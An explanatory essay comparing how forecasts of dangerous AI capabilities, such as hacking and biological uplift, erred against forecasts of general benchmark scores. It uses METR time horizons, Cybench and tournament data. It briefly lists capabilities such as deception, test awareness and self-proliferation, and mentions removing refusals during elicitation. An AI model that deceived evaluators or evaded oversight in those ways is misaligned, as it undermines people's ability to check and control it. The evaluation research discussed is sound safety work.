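# Whether dangerous capability forecasts erred like general AI capability forecasts

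## What does it mean for a dangerous capability forecast to be wrong?

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could contribute to serious harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. A dangerous capability forecast predicts when AI systems will have such an ability, or how strong it will be by a certain date. The date matters because safeguards take time to build. If the capability arrives before the forecast date, developers lack the safeguards they need. If it arrives after, they spend money and restrict useful products before the risk exists.

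Forecasters have also spent years predicting general capabilities, such as how well AI systems would solve mathematics problems, write software or answer examination questions. Many of those forecasts were too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of risks from AI, puts this strongly, calling it a decade of surprises for experts. Its examples include a 2021 forecasting contest on two hard tests. Anyone planning safeguards from hazard forecasts should assume earlier dates if those forecasts share the error, but not otherwise.

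### Dangerous and general capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, persuasion, political strategy, long-horizon planning, building other AI systems, awareness of being under test, and self-proliferation (a system copying itself and paying for its own computers). The list leaves out browsing the internet and understanding text, although both could help with several of the nine. An ability is included mostly because it can be used to exert influence, threaten security or escape oversight, and the underlying skill may be quite ordinary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with examples: a system that writes working code can also help to write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might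 help someone plan an attack.

This overlap is the main reason to expect hazards to arrive along with general progress. Shevlane and colleagues thought the link was close enough to cause trouble between companies, because a developer could infer from a rival's hazard results that it was falling behind in general capability. But a correlation doesn't show how much general ability a given harm requires, or what else is needed. Much of a cyberattack is software work, while a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Bengio and colleagues consider it hard to judge how much material barriers still limit people.

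A capability also differs from a propensity, which is a system's tendency to use its capabilities. A model that refuses every question about viruses may still have the knowledge to answer them. Hazard forecasts are mostly about capability, so a test that counts refusals as failures can understate the capability being forecast.

### Scores, announcements and effects

Hazard forecasts predict three kinds of thing: a score on a test that stands in for the hazard, an announcement by a developer, or a measured practical effect. Invented examples of each might read:

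- By the end of the year, the best model will correctly answer 60% of the questions in a written test on rescuing failed laboratory experiments.
- By the end of the year, some developer will announce that a model has crossed its threshold for helping novices produce a known pathogen.
- In a trial at the end of the year, novices who have the model will finish a set laboratory procedure at least twice as often as novices who have only the internet.

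The announcement depends on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that a developer or researcher defines in advance and that should trigger safeguards when crossed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research organisation METR found such thresholds in nine of twelve published company safety policies. The wording of the thresholds varies a good deal, and companies often rely on private tests, which outsiders have trouble checking.

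The trial measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. It is usually a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the system and compare the two groups. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces several conflicting senses of the word "uplift". Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, apply it to any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI institute ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one. In OpenAI's sense, a model shows uplift if it scores higher on a test than an earlier model, even if no human participants are involved.

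Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions in the written test. In the trial, 11 of the 100 novices with the model finish the procedure, against 10 of the 100 with only the internet. For the same model in the same month, the score forecast came true by a clear margin and the effect forecast failed badly. Both can happen because the relevant details are already picked out in a written question, while a novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, judge the reply and carry out the advice by hand. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world, and often seem to overstate usefulness.

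The developer might or might not announce that the model has crossed the threshold. If it sees the 70% and has no trial result, it may treat the threshold as crossed because it cannot rule this out. Several developers made such precautionary designations in 2025 and released models with extra safeguards, so a forecast can come true because a company was careful. A forecast can also fail because the company no longer has the relevant threshold. Anthropic dropped cyber capabilities as a threshold category from its safety policy in February 2026, as Anterola and colleagues note, so a forecast that Anthropic would declare a cyber threshold crossed under that policy would fail however good its models became at hacking.

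Researchers would like to get from scores to effects without a new trial each time, because a trial can take months and new models arrive much faster. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) contains a proposal for doing this by regression, a statistical method for estimating one quantity from others:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the uplift in some harmful task, each BM is a model's score on a public test, and each β is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point change in that score. A forecaster who treats a test score as a measure of danger in effect assumes that its β is large. In the invented case, β was close to zero.

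Surveys often mix these targets. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author took part in a survey about AI in 2025, lists five questions on test scores, four on the risk categories of OpenAI's safety framework, one on revenue and one on public attention. A respondent's overall score on such a survey is therefore weak evidence of how well they forecast any one target.

### How to score a forecast

A group's forecast is usually reported as a median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted. It may be a median score ("60% by December") or a median date. An individual's median date is the date by which that person thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. When the question is whether an event will happen, the forecaster gives a probability.

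Scoring a forecast also requires a resolution, which is a ruling on what happened. In *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025*, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would report a pre-safeguard cybersecurity risk score of Medium or higher by the end of 2025. The question resolved Yes. The ruling was about what OpenAI reported, so a forecaster could have been right about the report while holding mistaken views about the models.

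The simplest measure of error for a numerical forecast is the signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports a median forecast of 60% for a test of simple computer use. The best score was 72.6%, so the forecast was an underestimate with a signed error of −12.6 points. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports an overestimate. The median respondent expected 27% of novices with AI access to complete three laboratory tasks, but 5.2% did, a signed error of about +22 points.

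An underestimate puts a capability too low or too late, and an overestimate puts it too high or too early. These terms are safer to use than the sign of the error, which flips for dates. A forecast of 2030 for something that happens in 2026 is four years too high as a number, but it underestimates progress.

The size of a forecast's error also depends on whether it is measured in points or in time. A 20-point miss is a two-month delay on a test where the best score rises 10 points a month, but it could be a very long delay on a test where the best score has barely changed in a year. Anyone claiming that dangerous capability forecasts erred "by as much" as general ones therefore has to choose a unit first.

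Date forecasts are also hard to score fairly before the predicted dates have passed. If someone predicted in 2022 that an event would happen in 2030, a review in 2026 can show that the forecast was too late, if the event has already happened, but cannot show that it was too early. A 2026 review that counts only events that have occurred will therefore find many long-range forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress and hardly any that overestimated it, even if the forecasters were unbiased.

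For probabilities the standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to an announcement:

The announcement comes: (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64  
No announcement comes: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect score is zero, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. One question is weak evidence, since events with a 20% chance do happen, so forecasters average the score over many questions. Because the score squares the difference between forecast and outcome, it doesn't show the direction of the error. Someone who gives too little probability to new capabilities can have the same score as someone who gives too much.

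Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't work in practice for very rare harms. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. After a year without an epidemic, the 0.3% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.000009 and the 1.5% forecast a score of 0.000225. Both scores are nearly perfect, even though one estimate is five times the other. Uplift trial results are probably about the closest thing to actual harm that forecasts can be scored on.

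A forecaster can be inaccurate without being biased. Suppose two forecasters each predict the results of four tests. Ana's signed errors are −10, −12, −10 and −8 points, and Ben's are −10, +12, −10 and +8. Both miss by 10 points on average. Ana's forecasts are biased because they are all too low, and adding 10 points to her next one would probably improve it. Ben's average signed error is zero, so no such adjustment would help him. The claim that experts underestimate AI means that their forecasts are biased low, like Ana's.

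### Where the error comes from

Many forecasts choose an indicator, estimate how fast it is changing, and solve for the date at which it crosses a threshold, a method that *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) criticises. The best-known indicator is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated reliability such as 50% or 80%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers time human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, and the model may finish them much faster than the human did. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring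 AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the best models had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

If H₀ is today's horizon, H* the horizon at which the hazard begins and D the doubling time, the recipe gives

months until the threshold = D × log₂(H*/H₀)

If, hypothetically, today's horizon were 2 hours, the threshold 32 hours and the doubling time seven months, the horizon would reach the threshold after four doublings, or 28 months.

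Misjudging what models can do today changes H₀. If better testing would have shown a horizon of 4 hours, only three doublings remain and models reach the threshold after 21 months, seven months earlier than forecast. Misjudging the speed of improvement changes D. If the starting point is correct but the doubling time is four months, models reach the threshold after 16 months, a year earlier than forecast. With a threshold of 512 hours, the error from misjudging current capability is still seven months, but the error from misjudging speed grows to two years. So if forecasts miss by more when the threshold is further away, misjudged speed is the more likely cause.

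A forecast's starting point depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance through tools, prompts, computing budget and the removal of refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques that include giving the model access to a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and adding a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it work through a task in many steps. It cites research in which such techniques raised performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. Even a model's developers can miss what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step improved its results considerably.

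Nobody has settled how much elicitation is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) aims for the score that a motivated bad actor could probably reach with comparable effort, and concedes that some further improvement will always be possible. Anyone forecasting "the best score by December" must therefore guess how well testers will elicit the model's capabilities as well as how capable the model will be.

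The last source of error is a dispute over how a question should be resolved. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* records that OpenAI replaced its safety framework in April 2025. Forecasts about the old framework's risk levels still had most of the year to run, so somebody had to decide what the new levels meant for the old questions. Such a decision can make a correct forecast incorrect even when the models' capabilities haven't changed, and it doesn't show whether the forecaster understood AI progress.

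### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that dangerous capability forecasts underestimate progress as general capability forecasts do, because both involve the same improving skills and the same people misjudging how fast they improve. If so, forecasts of scores on dangerous capability tests should be too low about as often as forecasts of mathematics or coding scores, and by a similar number of months. The best test would have the same forecasters answer both kinds of question at the same time.

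The other hypothesis is that hazard forecasts err differently from general capability forecasts because of thresholds and elicitation. The timing of a company's announcement that a model has crossed a threshold would then depend on company policy as well as capability. The announcement could come early because the company is cautious, or late because it changed the threshold's wording. Hazard results could also exceed forecasts if testers remove refusals and build good tools, and fall short if they do neither. If this hypothesis is right, the errors should vary in size, and perhaps direction, with what was forecast and how the models were tested.

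Forecasters might underestimate hazard scores, for the same reasons they underestimated mathematics scores, and still overestimate what novices can do in a laboratory.

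## How far off were forecasts of mathematics, coding and general benchmarks?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt's research group had released one of the tests, MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems with free-form answers. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice examination questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tests covered recognising actions in videos and classifying pictures altered to fool the model. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy.

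The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by June 2023, 31% by June 2024 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt found even that surprisingly fast. The results for June 2022 were:

| Test | Forecast | Result | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 |
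| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 |

By 2022, AI systems had almost reached the MATH score that forecasters expected for 2025. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges that should contain the result nine times in ten. The forecasters overestimated progress only on altered pictures, which test a system's reliability under attack more than its knowledge.

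When a benchmark score rises in jumps, forecast errors are better measured in time than in points, because the error in points can depend heavily on the date the question resolves. On MATH, a mathematics model called Minerva scored the 50.3%, and its developers published the result on the day the question resolved. Minerva raised the record from about 7%, according to Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*. If the question had closed a day earlier, the same 12.7% forecast would have been almost six points too high. The error in time would hardly have changed, because models would still have reached 50% about three years before the forecasters expected.

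Poor forecasters may not fully explain the error. Hypermind's prize money came to about $20 per person per question, and its software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, which used software without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance to a MATH score above 50.3% in 2026, and Minerva reached 50.3% four years before then.

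### Forecasts after the jump

Steinhardt registered his forecasts for June 2023 about two weeks after Minerva came out. By then, the best MATH score was 69.6% and the best MMLU score, from OpenAI's GPT-4, was 86.4%. His median forecast was slightly too high for MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and slightly too low for MMLU, where it fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did a little better. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters had predicted 21% for the same MATH question, which was 49 points too low, so one more year of evidence removed most of the error.

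Hypermind's forecasters also had a chance to revise their predictions after Minerva, but their median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was still too low, at 72.5%. Steinhardt said publicly that it looked too low, because he estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. The eventual result was 14 points above the median, and the forecasters could have predicted a higher score from research that was already published.

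Steinhardt admits that his success rests on only two questions, but he had also written down his reasons. He expected MMLU to rise mainly because developers would build larger models, and it did. He thinks experts can forecast reasonably well with some practice and the right incentives, and that their informal remarks are less reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, which would give forecasters that practice.

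### The 2022 tournament

A larger group faced similar questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and domain experts in subjects such as AI and biosecurity. Thirty-eight of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI tests: MATH, MMLU, a test of reading comprehension on long texts called QuALITY, and the date by which an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems did that in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened:

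| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a test score, the probability a forecaster gave the result is most naturally read as the probability of a score at least that high, since any exact score is very unlikely. An unbiased forecaster would give some results 10% and others 90%, but the average over many questions would be about 50%. Both groups gave all four outcomes probabilities well below 50%, except that the domain experts came close on QuALITY.

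These probabilities measure how surprising a result was, given how unsure the forecaster had been. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, a probability p converts to a distance from the forecaster's median as follows:

z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the result exceeded the median, and Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile of the bell curve into that number. The superforecasters' 9.3% on MATH gives a z of 1.3, and their 2.3% on the Olympiad gives 2.0. The domain experts' z values are 0.8 and 1.4. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so real forecasts are lopsided and these values are only rough.

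The conversion doesn't show how many points a forecast missed by. Suppose two people expect a score of 60% and the result is 80%. The first person's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives a score of 80% or higher about a 2% chance. The second's has a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives it about a 16% chance. Both missed by 20 points, but the first was far too confident.

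The tournament's superforecasters probably gave the MATH and MMLU results less probability than the AI experts did because their central estimates were lower, not because of overconfidence. Steinhardt found that the superforecasters had entered wider ranges than the experts on both benchmarks, and a wider range normally leaves more room for a high score. He also reports that the experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. They gave the actual result a 21.4% probability, so it should lie between those figures, and their median was probably less than 15 points too low.

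The superforecasters had started much lower. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks they had missed Minerva's result, possibly for lack of time, while the experts may have known about it. The superforecasters raised their estimates in the later stage, but these were still too low.

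The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Both groups also expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The domain experts predicted more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member beat a simple extension of current trends. The experts' better results on AI are therefore weak evidence that they understood AI progress better, because a general habit of expecting fast change in one's own field would have had the same effect.

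### Coding forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Some forecasts still underestimated progress in late 2025, after several years of surprises and even though many forecasters knew about the earlier errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The median forecast had placed that score at least four years too late.

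This error is less dramatic than it looks because the hard set had only 15 problems. A forecast of 14% amounts to two problems solved, and GPT-5.2 solved five. One reader of the institute's post pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. By that count, GPT-5.2 solved two more problems than those models had together. The forecast was certainly too low, since the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more. But an error of several years that depends on three programming problems deserves little weight by itself.

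METR's time horizon is a better test because it draws on many more tasks. LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best value was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The best value had therefore risen most of the way to the experts' year-end forecast within three weeks.

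The forecast also shows how fast the experts thought the horizon was growing. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4/1.5), or about 1.2, doublings, and they allowed a little over eight months for it:

D ≈ 8.4 / 1.18 ≈ 7.1 months

That is almost exactly the long-run doubling time that METR published in 2025. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a much shorter doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April would become about 5.8 hours in December, if the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. The experts may have reached 3.4 hours some other way, but it looks as if they started from the right horizon and used an outdated doubling time.

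### How solid is METR's trend?

Part of the faster doubling comes from a change in the test. METR's original tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023. When METR switched to a larger set of tasks, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions made the trend steeper, though the models were the same. Over a year, the old doubling time multiplies the horizon by 4.6 and the new one by 6.9. A forecast made in 2025 by extending the 165-day trend would look too low in 2026 even if only the measurement had changed.

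*METR Time Horizons* (2026), an analysis of the same update, puts recent growth even higher, at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies devote a sizeable share of their computing budget to reinforcement learning and can no longer raise that share as quickly.

METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is nearly five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR's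 data can therefore support a claim that forecasters misjudged the rate of progress, but the horizons are too uncertain for us to conclude much from the difference between a forecast of 3.4 hours and a measurement of 3.1.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it doesn't explain the underestimates of 2026, because the best models had passed that range by then.

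### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, expected faster progress than the LEAP panel did. In January 2026 the longest 50% time horizon on METR's original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, and she predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, which meant doubling about every five months. By early March she considered the forecast clearly too conservative, as she recalls in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

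It may be hard to establish how far off Cotra's forecast was. She noted in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour time horizon accurately, and METR sometimes skips a model because it has limited capacity. METR's researchers were still finding rapid improvement in November 2026, but the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If models keep improving beyond what METR can measure, a forecast that was too low can look accurate.

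Cotra also chose ten tasks from five fields. In each field she picked one that she thought AI systems had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If her probabilities were right, she could expect about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones to fall. She reviewed them on 13 August, with help from two AI models:

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
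|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a 100-guest wedding: far off |
| Video | Four-minute film with a plot: close | Festival-quality film over ten minutes: not yet |
| Game design | Decent two-hour visual novel: probably done | Ten-hour game of high quality: not yet |
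| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Paper for a top journal or conference: ambiguous |

Several systems had scored 42 out of 42 at the Olympiad in July. The evidence on the journal paper was ambiguous. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write it up.

Cotra's impression was that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her table supports a weaker claim. With four and a half months left in the year, AI systems had clearly done two of the easier tasks, probably done a third, and done at most one of the harder ones. If they finished the year having done four or five easier tasks and one or two harder ones, her probabilities would have been about right. In mathematics, however, AI systems were well ahead of her expectations. She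 also points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI systems too.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasters have overestimated progress. A year earlier, Cotra's forecasts in the AI 2025 survey were too high on nearly every benchmark. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to predict faster progress than occurred. Underestimates are therefore clearest in forecasts made from 2021 onwards.

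The best-known forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025 that describes, period by period, how AI systems might take over AI research. In February 2026 its authors compared its quantitative predictions with events up to the end of 2025 and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months.

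Some of the shortfall came from the starting point. The scenario overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its study of real developers. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project said that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of that year. They think this arguably made the grade too harsh. Later in 2026 they raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. By then they had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, so the rise doesn't by itself prove that progress caught up with the scenario.

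FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) tracks how the scenario's forecasters changed their dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median had slipped to late 2029 and Eli Lifland's to early 2032. In April, both moved about a year and a half earlier, largely because METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete, was doubling every four months rather than the five and a half they had assumed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines and found the scenario farfetched, moved from 2032 to 2031. These forecasts can't be scored yet, but they show that people who had expected very fast progress pushed their dates later during 2025, then partly reversed the change within months.

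Benchmarks may also overstate how well AI handles real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work that staff give to AI systems. He concludes that both *AI 2027* and extensions of METR's trend greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either predicted. Naam suspects that tests favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. If he is right, forecasters can underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate performance on real work in the same year. The low benchmark forecasts would still be wrong, because those forecasters were asked to predict scores.

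### How the error changed with the year and the forecaster

Putting the forecasts in units of time makes them easier to compare:

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Hypermind forecasters | MATH at 52% by June 2025 | Almost reached three years early |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* authors | Scenario up to the end of 2025 | About three months behind |
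| Late 2025 | LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro at 33% by the end of 2030 | Reached at least four years early |
| Spring 2026 | LEAP experts | 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | At 3.1 hours with over seven months left |

The three-month figure follows from the 65% grade: over the nine months from April to December, reality covered about six months of the scenario.

Forecasters didn't steadily improve. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did well in 2022, when they had just seen a large jump in performance and were predicting only a year ahead. Three years later, the median LEAP expert's forecast for a coding test was again far too low. Errors were also larger when forecasters looked further ahead. Experts who missed by three problems on the LiveCodeBench forecast for 2026 were off by years on the date, because they expected such slow progress between 2026 and 2030. This pattern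 is consistent with forecasters misjudging the speed of progress, as is the seven-month doubling time in the 2026 horizon forecast.

Forecasters usually erred in the direction of their prior views. In 2022 the superforecasters expected less from AI than the domain experts did and missed by more. *AI 2027* predicted far more than either group and overshot, but by months. Superforecasters do not always expect less than experts, though. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP asked the same people twice to rate how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters raised their average answer by 0.39 and experts by 0.20. The median superforecaster now expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

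People who followed the field closely also underestimated progress in 2026. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how AI was affecting research at Anthropic, and reported on 5 November that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released, which most forecasters could not see. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with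 Mythos.

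## When the same forecasters predicted cyber, coding and mathematics scores, which did they miss?

In the AI 2025 survey, about 420 people predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach by the end of 2025 on five tests. One test, Cybench, measures hacking ability, and the others cover software engineering, everyday computer use, mathematics and machine learning research. Largely the same people answered all five questions within the same few weeks, so if they did worse on the cyber question, differences in who answered or when can't be the reason.

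Binksmith, Dean and Lifland ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and describe it in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). Every question was optional. 345 people answered the Cybench question, 378 answered the software engineering question, and at least 302 answered both.

The organisers found most of the respondents through social media and the newsletter of AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers about AI. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If anything, such a group would probably overestimate how fast AI systems improve at hacking.

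About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The best reported score on FrontierMath, the mathematics test, rose from 2% to 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after.

| Test | Best score when people answered | Median forecast | Result | Signed error |
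|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |

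Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional contests in which teams look for weaknesses in computer programs. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest task and about 25 hours for the hardest. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from Python software projects. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches an expert's solution, so a system that beats the expert's solution scores above 1.

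The Cybench result comes from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of 39 tasks. Planned Obsolescence notes that Anthropic had not rebuilt the fortieth. Counting that task as a failure would lower the result to 80%, still far above the forecast.

### Comparing high scores with middling ones

Errors in points are hard to compare between tests with different scores. A forecast of 88% can't be more than 12 points too low, while a forecast of 62% can be 38 points too low. A gain of five points also means more near the top: going from 90% to 95% halves the number of failures, and going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. Log-odds allow for this. If p is the share of tasks solved, its log-odds are

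L = ln(p / (1 − p))

For Cybench:

Forecast: ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49  
Result: ln(0.82 / 0.18) = 1.52  
Signed error: 0.49 − 1.52 = −1.03

In other words, the ratio of solved tasks to unsolved ones was about 2.8 times what the median forecaster expected.

We can convert RE-Bench scores to fractions by dividing them by a maximum score. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) use a maximum of 1.67, an average of the best scores that the test's designers thought possible.

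| Test | Forecast (log-odds) | Result (log-odds) | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 0.49 | 1.52 | −1.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.99 | 1.44 | +0.55 |
| OSWorld | 0.41 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| FrontierMath | −0.41 | −0.38 | −0.03 |
| RE-Bench | 0.66 | 0.74 | −0.08 |

Cybench still has the largest error. The errors on the four general tests average −0.03, so their median forecasts show almost no bias. But the score on OSWorld, a test of harmless office work, exceeded its forecast by about as much as the SWE-bench score fell short.

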